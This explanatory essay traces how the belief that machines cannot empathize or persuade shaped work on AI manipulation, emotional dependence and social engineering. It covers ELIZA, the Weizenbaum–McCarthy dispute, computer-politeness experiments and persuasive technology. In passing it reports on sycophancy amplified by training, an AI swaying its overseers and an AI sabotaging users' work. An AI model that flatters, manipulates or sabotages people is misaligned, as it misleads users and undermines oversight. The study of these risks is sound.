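# How the belief that empathy and persuasion are uniquely human shaped AI risk priorities

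## The claim, its three meanings and what would count as delay

Since the early years of computing, many people have held that only humans are capable of empathy and persuasion. The World Economic Forum's *New Economy Skills* (December 2025) stated that machines "cannot empathize, inspire or build trust". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI system increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, and that the people who chatted with it rated it as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

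Anyone who agreed with the Forum had little reason to prepare for machines that could persuade people or win their affection. Manipulation, emotional dependence and social engineering all depend on that ability. The belief could be wrong, and work on these risks could have come late, without the belief having caused the delay. People also use the same words to express several different beliefs.

### Feeling, effect and roles

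The Forum's sentence mixes two of these meanings. Whether a machine can empathize may depend on whether it feels anything. But inspiring people and building trust are effects on listeners, which researchers can study by asking them or watching what they do.

The claim about feeling is that machines do not feel or understand anything when they appear to empathize. The claim about effect is that machines cannot change people's minds, make them feel understood or win their attachment. The claim about roles is that machines should not do work such as therapy or care, however capable they are.

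A widower might tell a chatbot that his house is too quiet, and the program might respond with a question about what he misses most. Even if the program feels nothing, so that the claim about feeling is true, he may feel understood, come back every night and, a month later, follow the program's advice about selling the house. If he does, the claim about effect is false, whether or not the program feels anything.

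The claim about effect follows from the claim about feeling only if someone must feel concern to make another person feel cared for. This is a decent rule of thumb among people, since those who fake concern tend to give themselves away over a long acquaintance. In a text conversation, though, the reader has only the words to go on.

The premise usually goes unstated. In *New Economy Skills*, the World Economic Forum put the potential for AI to transform tasks tied to empathy, creativity, leadership and curiosity at 13%, because such tasks depend on human judgement, context and "lived experience". The report thus bases a forecast about jobs on a claim about what machines are. Eleven months earlier, the Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* had listed empathy and active listening among the skills with "no substitution potential" for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.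 Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of a job-search company, supplied the underlying ratings by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assess its own abilities across more than 2,800 skills. The assessment covered the model's theoretical knowledge of each skill, its ability to solve problems involving that skill, and the skill's need for physical presence or manual action. It did not cover whether people talking to the model felt heard. A low score may therefore be a fair guide to whether software can replace a nurse, but not to whether it can win a patient's trust.

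People can hold the claim about roles while conceding that machines can do a great deal. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) said that computers read facial expressions more accurately than people do. It then quoted the writer Geoff Colvin, who argued that patients want to hear a diagnosis from a doctor "even if a computer supplied it". His argument depends on what people want, which can change, but not on machines being unable to console or convince anyone.

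### The three risks

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. It includes honest argument and appeals to emotion or authority. Manipulation is narrower and means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It can come from a person, such as a propagandist, using an AI tool, or from an AI system whose objectives have drifted from those of its developers and whose outputs sway the people meant to oversee it. It can also happen without anyone intending it, when a company tunes a product to keep users talking and the product learns to manipulate them.

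Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system for comfort or company that is hard to give up and harms the user's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written for governments, describes it in nearly clinical terms as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Being fond of a chatbot or using one daily does not meet that description. The risk is most obvious with companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants, but people also grow attached to assistants they started using for work.

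Social engineering is the security industry's term for deceiving people into giving away money, information or access. The familiar form is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that appears to come from a bank or a colleague. Social engineering requires less capability from a machine than the other two risks do. A fraudster who can write to a million people cheaply can profit even if very few are fooled, so a system far worse than a skilled con artist may still be dangerous.

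Manipulation is the hardest of the three to define. Many experts contrast it with rational persuasion, which Bengio and colleagues describe as influence through honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They add that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Many kinds of influence fit neither definition. A charity's photograph of a hungry child, for example, is not an argument, but donors know it is meant to make them give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the questions of whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion counts as manipulation, and whether manipulation is always wrong. "Full awareness" is also a demanding standard, since few people could say exactly why an argument persuaded them.

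The dispute affects developers who try to train manipulation out of a system. They have to decide whether to serve what users want in the moment or what they would want on reflection, and a rule strict enough to stop manipulation will probably also restrict useful teaching and emotional support. The dispute also limits what experiments can show, because most measure whether people changed their minds and few establish how well those people understood what was happening to them. This hardly matters for testing the claim about effect, since honest and dishonest influence both refute it, but it matters more for deciding which studies count as work on the risk.

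### How a language model learns to please

Today's chatbots run on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first adjust billions of numerical settings until the program predicts well across a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. People console, flatter, sell and argue in that writing, and the program picks up those patterns along with the grammar. Developers then turn this raw predictor into a usable assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers get higher scores.

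Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this step. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. In the usual statistical model of paired comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores determines how often raters choose one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

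Suppose a user holds a false belief, and raters pick the answer that endorses it over the answer that corrects it 73% of the time. The endorsing answer then ends up with a score one unit higher. Ideal training on those scores changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how hard the developers push towards high scores. In one example, β is 1, all endorsing answers share one score, and all correcting answers share another. A model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time before this training will then endorse it about 40% of the time afterwards.

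A model can become sycophantic without any wish to flatter, because training amplifies a bias that came from the raters. The effect is small where the original model almost never endorses the false belief. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Some researchers extend the term sycophancy to emotional validation and undeserved praise, which brings it close to the warmth that users of companion chatbots describe. Developers can also train for influence directly. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which training on whether users were convinced made models even more persuasive.

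### Reading an effect in percentage points

Experiments on persuasion mostly report their results in percentage points, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, or between two percentages. Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical procedure. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. Without the control group, researchers would mistake any change caused by answering the same question twice for persuasion.

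An average effect of 10 points can mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 while the rest did not move, so it does not show what percentage of people changed their minds. The AI systems in that research had an average effect of about 14 points in the main comparison, but 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it by the end of the conversation.

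Ratios need similar care. In the fundraising study, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. "More than three times" is an accurate description of that result, but it makes the effect sound much larger than the amounts in pence do. Points on different scales also can't be compared directly. Bengio and colleagues list, in a single table, a 17-point shift in people's beliefs about trivia answers (human partners managed 9) and a 40-point rise in the rate of errors people made when an AI system set out to sabotage their work. The first figure measures belief and the second measures mistakes, so the larger number does not show that sabotage is easier than persuasion.

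Most studies measure persuasion minutes after the conversation ends. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.4 to 3.3. Because that range excludes zero, some of the effect had probably lasted. Participants in a paid study also sit through the whole conversation, whereas a persuader outside the laboratory has to get people's attention and compete with others for it. Laboratory effects are good evidence that machines can persuade, but much weaker evidence about how many votes or savings accounts are at stake.

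### The test for delay

The belief caused delay only if the people who set priorities held the claim about effect, had access to evidence against it, and would have acted earlier without the belief.

The people who set priorities are a smaller group than the public, including research directors, funders, company safety teams, security agencies and legislators, and we need to establish what each of them believed. A labour economist's confidence in human empathy cannot explain what a security agency did, unless the agency relied on the economist. They must also have held the claim about machines' effect on people. A researcher convinced that chatbots feel nothing may fear them more for that reason, because a chatbot can win its users' trust without caring about them. Someone may oppose machine therapists because she expects patients to become attached to them. Quotations about cold, unfeeling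 machines are therefore weak evidence unless we know what the speaker expected those machines to do to people.

Evidence counts as available only if it existed at the time and was relevant to the claim. An experiment published in 2025 cannot show that anybody was inattentive in 2015. Evidence that people are polite to a simple program is some reason to doubt the claim about effect, but it does not come close to showing that a program could change a vote or empty a bank account. Where no good evidence existed, doubting that machines could persuade was a reasonable guess, and there is little reason to blame anyone for making it.

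The hardest part to establish is whether people would have acted earlier without the belief, because nobody can rerun history. Written reasons from the time help, since they may show whether a funder passed over manipulation because it thought machines were incapable of it or for some other reason. Comparisons help more. The belief explains little if groups that never held the claim about effect started just as late as groups that did. It explains a good deal if a group dropped the claim after a new result and experiments or rules quickly followed, while nothing else had changed. "Acting" here has to mean a step that takes money or effort, such as a funded study, a test before a product's release or a law. Including a danger in a long list is weak evidence that anyone took it seriously.

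The late start could also have happened because early systems were too weak to be worth studying, other risks seemed more serious, tools for measuring influence were poor, companies had an interest in engaging products, or researchers in different fields did not read one another's work.

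## 1950 to 1976: Turing, ELIZA and the dispute over computer therapy

### Turing's list

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator reads typed answers and tries to tell a machine from a person. He then answered people who, by his account, believed a machine would never be kind or friendly, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love, or make someone fall in love with it.

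Turing did not separate the last two items, although falling in love belongs to the claim about feeling and making someone fall in love belongs to the claim about effect.

Turing replied that people usually gave no support for these claims and were generalising from the machines they had met, which were ugly and useless for anything but one narrow job. He compared this to the way English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He traced many of the limits to how little most machines could store. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

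This is a good answer to the complaint that machines cannot vary their behaviour, but a weaker one to the claims about kindness and love, which Turing never took up one by one. He came closest when he discussed the strawberries, where he partly conceded his opponents' point about attachment. He thought a machine's inability to enjoy them matters because it makes it harder for a person and a machine to be friends in the way that two people are.

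Turing also suspected that many of these objections were really about consciousness. He quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "be warmed by flattery". Turing answered that nobody can directly observe another person's feelings either, and that we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". But Jefferson had added in passing that a machine might "artificially signal" such feelings, which he called "an easy contrivance". Anyone who accepted Jefferson's argument should therefore have expected machines that seemed warm without feeling anything.

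Turing thought that pride and fear also made people doubt that machines could think. He described an objection, seldom voiced openly, that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot exist. He expected this feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. If he was right, some of the people best placed to study the question had a motive to avoid it, although there was little to study in 1950 because no computer could hold a conversation.

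### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a program that could at least appear to converse. Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA* how a user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, which typed its answer on the same typewriter. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and never set out to invent the chatbot.

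ELIZA took its lines from a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school. Such therapists mostly turn a patient's words back to the patient. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking.

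A script is a list of keywords. Each keyword has patterns for taking a sentence apart, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules, and each pattern has templates for building a reply, which he called reassembly rules. The largest script he had tried by 1966 contained about 50 keywords. The script he printed with the paper is complete enough for a reader to trace how the program processes "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," the input that begins one of his published examples.

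1. **Scanning.** ELIZA reads from left to right and looks up each word. "Well" is not a keyword, so when the program reaches the comma it throws away everything up to that point. If it had already found a keyword, it would have thrown away everything after the comma instead.
2. **Swapping pronouns.** During the scan, ELIZA replaces "my" with "your" and "me" with "you". The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
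3. **Ranking.** Keywords can have a rank, and the highest rank wins. Here "my", with a rank of 2, is the only candidate. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA asks about the people who laughed. "Computer" has a rank of 50 and beats almost anything else a user might type.
4. **Decomposing.** The first pattern under "my" requires a family word such as "mother" somewhere after "your". "Boyfriend" is not on the family list, so the pattern fails. The next pattern is (0 YOUR 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It splits the text into three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
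5. **Reassembling.** The first template for that pattern is (YOUR 3), meaning the word "your" followed by the third part. ELIZA types YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The next time the same pattern matches, the program moves on to the next template, so that it does not repeat itself too soon.

When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA can respond with a filler such as "Please go on" or with a reply it saved earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program builds a second reply and saves it for later. In the published conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", which matches no keyword. ELIZA responds with the oldest reply in its store, a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. A reader may take this retrieved sentence for a therapist's insight.

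### What users did, and what people later said they did

Weizenbaum hoped that explaining the program would stop it from seeming magical. He also understood why it worked on people. The therapist's pose, he wrote, helps the speaker "to maintain his sense of being heard and understood", and the speaker supplies the missing knowledge and insight himself. An odd reply may even raise the speaker's opinion of his conversation partner, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. The illusion ends only when these invented reasons accumulate and contradict one another.

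Weizenbaum had little evidence about ELIZA's users. In 1966 he reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, how long they had talked to it or what they knew beforehand. He also asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous.

Weizenbaum (1967) told the story about his secretary the following year, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. He wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. He watched her type a few sentences, and then she asked him to leave the room. He added that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". The anecdote is therefore evidence against the claim about effect, even though she was not deceived about what she was talking to. But it is one request by one person, who may simply have disliked her employer reading over her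 shoulder, though even then she seems to have been typing something she did not want him to see.

The same paper describes instructions that retellings tend to omit. Before a first session, users were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend that the program was a psychiatrist, and never drop the pretense, so some of their confiding was acting. When they did drop it, the program's replies quickly got worse.

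Weizenbaum made his most dramatic statements in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He recalled being startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) dates the remark about delusional thinking to 1967, but the 1967 paper does not contain it. The date matters because by 1976 Weizenbaum was a critic of his own field looking back over a decade.

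Other people added details to the story. In one popular version, Weizenbaum tells the secretary that he can read the logs of every conversation, and she is outraged. Neither the logs nor her outrage appears in the 1967 account. Many people who remember ELIZA never used Weizenbaum's program. Bernie Cosell wrote a version from the published description without seeing the original code. Berry recounts that in 1977 a hobby magazine published Shrager's 250-line version, which was short enough for owners of personal computers to type in by hand.

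The ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding or feeling, took its name from these reactions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. A person can make this mistake about a program without becoming attached to it, and can also confide in a program without believing that it understands, as the secretary apparently did.

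In a 1962 article about a program that played a board game, Weizenbaum had written that a programmer who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people for a time. He proposed scoring the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the length of time they took to catch on. Neither ELIZA paper reports such a score. Together the two papers gave some reason to doubt that machines could never make people feel understood, but they provided no evidence about lasting attachment, changed opinions or harm.

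In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that a program that easily created an illusion of understanding might also create an illusion of sound judgement. He warned that "a certain danger lurks there", because people were starting to base important decisions on what computers printed out. He also foresaw a more forceful ELIZA that would build up a picture of the user's beliefs and detect contradictions and rationalisations in them. He expected that conversations with it "would often turn into arguments". This was close to imagining a machine persuader, but he presented it as a goal for further work, not as a hazard.

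### Colby's proposal

Weizenbaum did not build DOCTOR as a treatment. Therapists' interest in automated therapy was among the reactions that shocked him, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of teaching notes from the University of St Andrews. The best known of these therapists was Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who also wrote computer programs.

In a 1966 paper with James Watt and John Gilbert, Colby argued that computer therapy, if it proved beneficial, could help mental hospitals that had too few therapists. Each therapist could see only one patient at a time, while a time-shared computer, which serves many users at once, could handle several hundred patients an hour. Therapists would keep their jobs and reach more people by helping to design and run the system.

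His argument requires only that typing to a program does patients some good, not that the program feels anything, so it depends on the claim about effect being false. He also treats the claim about roles as a matter of supply, since a limited machine may be worth having where patients would otherwise have no therapist.

At first Weizenbaum raised no moral objection in print. In 1967 he noted that Colby proposed to use conversational programs with real patients, and wrote that psychotherapy was not his own field. He allowed that the material might lead to "some therapeutic developments", but thought the unsolved technical problems were enormous enough to delay Colby's goal for a very long time.

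### The exchange with McCarthy

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum no longer based his objection on technical difficulty. He granted that computers can make psychiatric judgements and judicial decisions, but insisted that "they ought not be given such tasks". He wrote that they might even reach correct answers in some cases, but always on grounds that no human being should accept.

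John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", circulated a hostile draft review of Weizenbaum's book that spring. Weizenbaum answered on 16 April, and McCarthy replied two days later. Much of their quarrel was about whether the book owed its politics to the new left, whether the Defense Department was bad, and how the linguist Noam Chomsky's school treated its rivals. In *Some Thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's Book*, a note sent to McCarthy from MIT, Kuipers (1976) wrote that the book raised important concerns but that they were "obscured by harsh and sometimes shrill accusations".

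McCarthy had listed among the main points of Weizenbaum's book that nobody could make computers reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having claimed this and quoted page 210 of the book, where he had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued instead that people learn what they know by growing up as human beings, while a computer must acquire its knowledge in some other way. Its intelligence, however great, would therefore remain alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

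McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, took this to mean that computers can't understand humans, and disagreed. He pointed to people who can't see, hear or speak, yet develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that understanding is possible even when a great deal of ordinary experience is missing. But those people still have human bodies and grow up among other humans, which was the part of experience Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack.

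McCarthy could not see any objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what it does to the patient and the surgeon. He compared machine therapy to the way surgeons who spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew come to see everyone that way, including themselves. Weizenbaum believed a therapist must never lead a patient to regard himself as a mere object, and he feared that a computer therapist would necessarily do so. He therefore could not see how it could cure anyone in a full enough sense of the word.

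McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This settles much of the dispute about the word "cure", since both men would have rejected a treatment that relieved symptoms but damaged the person. They still disagreed about whether computer therapy must do such damage. Weizenbaum needed evidence from patients to show that it must, but he offered a comparison with surgeons. His own observations did not clearly support him. The users he described had treated a machine as a person, which is different from seeing themselves as machines, although he believed the first would encourage the second.

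McCarthy knew of no existing program he would support as a computer psychotherapist, and he thought work on one was premature until people understood mental processes better. One question he proposed for public debate was whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming it is tested for "efficacy and side-effects" with the usual precautions in medicine.

| | Weizenbaum in 1976 | McCarthy in 1976 |
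|---|---|---|
| Claim about feeling | Held part of it: computers would never understand some human matters as people do | Rejected the view that computers cannot understand humans |
| Claim about effect | Rejected it for emotional involvement, but denied that a machine could cure in the full sense | Set no permanent limit, but saw no program fit to treat patients |
| Claim about roles | Held it firmly | Rejected it, provided that programs passed medical tests |

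### Whether Weizenbaum thought that machines cannot

Many readers have taken Weizenbaum to be describing the limits of machines. The encyclopedia article *Computer Power and Human Reason*, copied on doc.surf, credits him with leading readers to recognise that computers lack the moral compass and empathy that certain judgements require. McCarthy's draft shows that a stronger version of this reading already existed when Weizenbaum's book came out.

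Other early readers understood Weizenbaum differently. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, read the book as arguing that it is immoral to give computers work that only people should do. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, another review, likewise described the book as being about activities that computers "ought not to engage in".

"Machines cannot" is wrong as an account of Weizenbaum's views on reasoning power. He wrote that it would be a mistake to argue that something is impossible for computers merely because we do not yet know how to do it. The phrase is closer to his views on human understanding, since he thought computers would always be outsiders to part of human life. But his 1967 paper suggests that even this limit rested partly on a judgement about what machines ought not to do. He argued there that no person fully understands another,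 so understanding is always a matter of what is good enough for some purpose. Someone who asserts that machines will never understand certain ideas can therefore mean at most that those ideas relate to purposes the speaker judges inappropriate for machines.

Weizenbaum objected to computer therapy because he expected it to change patients for the worse, so his work gave no support to the idea that machines do not affect people emotionally.

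### Why little research followed

Weizenbaum's fear was testable in principle. A researcher could have assigned some patients to a program and others to a human therapist, then asked both groups how they saw themselves. Neither Weizenbaum nor McCarthy proposed such a trial in their exchange of April 1976, and their positions gave them little reason to. McCarthy wanted tests of efficacy and side effects but had no program he thought worth testing. A good result on symptoms would not have answered Weizenbaum's objection, which was to the image of human beings that such therapy would spread.

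Technical work had meanwhile moved away from the illusion of understanding. In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA should reveal its misunderstandings rather than conceal them, and his new version did calculations and quizzed students on how to synchronise distant clocks. Colby later built PARRY, a 1972 program that simulated a paranoid patient. These were reasonable projects, but neither was a study of how a sympathetic machine affects its users.

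The belief that machines could not influence people emotionally does not explain this inactivity well, at least for the people in the dispute. Colby's work assumed that machines could, Weizenbaum had seen it happen in his own office, and McCarthy declined to set permanent limits on what machines could do. The weakness of the programs is a better explanation. ELIZA worked only while its users cooperated, and few people had access to a computer they could type to. Funders' beliefs are harder to establish. The Defense Department's research agency helped to pay for ELIZA, but nothing in the dispute shows that it passed over studies of emotional influence because it thought machines incapable of it. The main series of controlled experiments on how people respond socially to computers began in the 1990s.

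## 1990 to 2012: Experiments on how people treat computers socially

Weizenbaum left anecdotes about ELIZA's users, but no experiments. In the early 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, professors of communication at Stanford University, began laboratory tests of whether people treat computers the way they treat one another. Reeves and Nass (1996) recalled in *The Media Equation* that they had at first expected people to confuse media with real life only occasionally. They had shared the common view that people "don't have social relationships with tools", a version of the claim about effect. Dourish, who reviewed the book while at Apple's research laboratory, called their thesis "unusual". The claim about effect was thus a normal belief among people who studied computers, and Reeves and Nass gave it up because of their own results.

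### Politeness towards a computer

Reeves and Nass designed experiments by taking a published finding about how people treat each other, replacing the word "person" with "computer", and running the study again. One such finding is that people usually give kinder answers when a teacher asks "How did I do?" than when a stranger asks about the teacher.

For the politeness study, they recruited 22 people who used computers every day, many of whom could program. Each participant used a computer with a black-and-white screen that displayed only text and buttons. The program presented 20 facts about American life, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave a test, marked it and displayed a message praising its own performance as a tutor. Half the participants filled in an evaluation on that computer, and the other half filled in the same evaluation on a second computer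 across the room.

People who answered on the computer that had tutored them rated it higher on 20 of 22 adjectives, which included "friendly" and "competent", than people who answered on a second computer. Their answers also varied less, as answers tend to when people are being polite. When Reeves and Nass explained the result, every participant denied changing an answer to be polite to a computer. The pattern held when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer and when recorded voices replaced the text.

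Participants might have been polite to the programmer rather than the computer. Reeves and Nass replied that nobody reported thinking about the programmer, and that participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. If they were being polite to that person, their answers should have been just as kind as those of participants who used one computer. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on participants' reports of their own thinking, which Reeves and Nass elsewhere call unreliable.

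### Flattery, favours and teams

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested the effects of flattery from a computer, which is closer to manipulation than harmless politeness to a tutoring program is. B. J. Fogg, then a researcher at Stanford, and Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave sincere praise, insincere praise or neutral feedback. People in the insincere group knew the praise was unrelated to how well they were doing, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who got neutral feedback did. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise, although a study with 41 people in three groups could easily miss a moderate difference.

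This showed why sycophancy works, decades before anyone trained a chatbot on users' ratings. Mishra, who had published his own test of praise from computers in 2006, warned in *AI's Honey Trap* (2024) that AI systems designed to agree with people would make it harder for those people to encounter genuine disagreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues later found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 AI models affirmed users 49% more often than people did.

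Other experiments measured behavior, which is better evidence of influence than ratings. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. They also worked longer and did better work for it. The study found some evidence of retaliation too. In *Can Computers Be Teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some participants that they were on a team with a computer. Those participants were more open to the computer's influence and followed its suggestions more closely than participants who weren't told this.

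None of these programs was intelligent. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers a dominant or submissive "personality" by changing the wording on the screen. The 48 participants preferred the computer whose personality resembled their own.

These results contradict the strongest form of the claim about effect, that a machine has no social influence on people. But the sessions were short and little was at stake. They provided no evidence that a computer could change someone's politics or become hard to give up.

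### Applying social rules without thinking

Reeves and Nass concluded that people respond to media as they do to real people and places, and called this the media equation. The part about computers became known as "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA). In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning automatically, without considering whether the rules make sense.

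According to this theory, a computer that uses language, takes turns or acts as a teacher gives cues that came only from people for most of human history. Human brains evolved to respond to these cues immediately. Remembering that the source is a machine takes effort, which people are less likely to make when they are tired, distracted or absorbed in a task.

The theory does not require anyone to believe that computers have feelings, and Reeves and Nass deliberately chose participants who knew that they don't. They distinguished the automatic response from anthropomorphism, the mistaken belief that an object is human, and thought anthropomorphism was rare. They also advised readers to worry less about whether machines really resemble people, because "perceptions alone can alter a broad range of human behavior". By 1996, Reeves and Nass had thus separated the claim that computers have feelings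 from the claim that computers affect how people behave.

The evolutionary part of the theory is more speculative, since no experiment on politeness can show how a response evolved. But because it attributes the effect to an ancient feature of the brain, it predicts that the effect should appear in everyone and should not fade as people get used to computers.

### What happened when others checked

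Most of the Stanford experiments compared one way of using a computer with another. They could show that people are somewhat polite to computers, but not that people are as polite to computers as to each other. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, made that comparison by having 130 students discuss by text which items would best help them survive a plane crash in the desert. All the replies came from the same script, but the researchers told some students that they were talking to a computer program and others that they were talking to a student in the next room.

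| | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds spent per comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Statements about the relationship, including hostile ones | 2.8 | 11.9 |

In Shechtman and Horowitz's study, students who thought they were talking to a person made over four times as many remarks that build or contest a relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and attempts to take the lead, as those who thought they were talking to a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human. These results count against a literal reading of "media equal real life". They are less reassuring about persuasion, because Shechtman and Horowitz's students rated the supposed computer and the supposed person as equally expert. The results also suggest that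 a machine gains social influence when it passes for a person, which matters for social engineering.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment as closely as she could, with 132 people. She describes the original study as having 30 students in three groups of ten, one of which used a paper questionnaire, which differs from the account in *The Media Equation*. On her summary index, original participants who answered on the tutoring computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who answered on another computer gave it 4.5. That difference was about one and a half times the typical spread between individuals, which is very large for a psychology experiment. In Heyselaar's replication, both groups gave an average of 5.7. Her sample was large enough to rule out an effect close to the original size, but not a small one.

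Heyselaar suspects that the original effect came from novelty. In the early 1990s even experienced users mostly typed documents and email, so a computer that praised itself seemed strange. She cites other studies in which people did not respond socially to familiar technology. In another study she cites, people chatted with a bot for three weeks and felt less intimacy with each conversation. If she is right, the "ancient brain" explanation is wrong or badly incomplete.

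She raises another possible explanation for her result, which is that people now assume computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both machines. The scores fit this explanation, since the rating on the tutoring computer hardly changed between the two studies, while the rating on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. But the two studies' participants came from different countries and generations, so the comparison is only suggestive. The original result may also have been a fluke, since samples of ten per group often produce exaggerated effects.

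The failure tells us little about modern chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the classic experiments typically involved single interactions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas today's chatbots can remember and adapt to a user. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects CASA to apply to chatbots because they are new and give richer social cues, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

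Researchers in this field could also underestimate text. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, updated the theory by dividing cues into primary ones, such as faces and humanlike voices, and weaker secondary ones. They classed language as secondary because it does not always produce a strong social response. But they acknowledged that warm, informal language works better than cold language, and that a system's responsiveness alone can trigger social reactions. A program that writes fluently and answers what a person has just said has both advantages, even without a face.

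### Fogg's study of persuasive technology

Fogg turned the Stanford findings into a programme for changing people's behaviour. He introduced it as "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", at a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts.

He argued that computers can persuade in three ways. As tools, they make an action easier, as a heart-rate monitor does when it sounds an alarm during exercise. As media, they let people experience something, as a museum exhibit about HIV did by letting visitors see the consequences of hypothetical sexual choices. As social actors, they offer praise, support or disapproval. His example was a children's CD-ROM in which a character encouraged users to eat fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did.

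Fogg thought that computers could persuade too. His 2003 book, *Persuasive Technology*, lists advantages they have over people, including anonymity, the ability to handle huge volumes of data, and software that can reach many more people at once. These advantages are among the reasons people now worry about automated manipulation.

Two of Fogg's choices steered research away from questions that later became important. He held that machines have no intentions, so a computer counts as persuasive only if somebody designs, distributes or adopts it to change attitudes or behaviour. This definition excludes systems that learn to influence people without anyone planning it. He also advised researchers not to compare computer persuasion with persuasion from other sources, which he called a "dead end". He reasoned that if one program beats one pamphlet, the result holds only for that pair, because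 too many things differ between them. He recommended comparing one feature of a computer with another instead.

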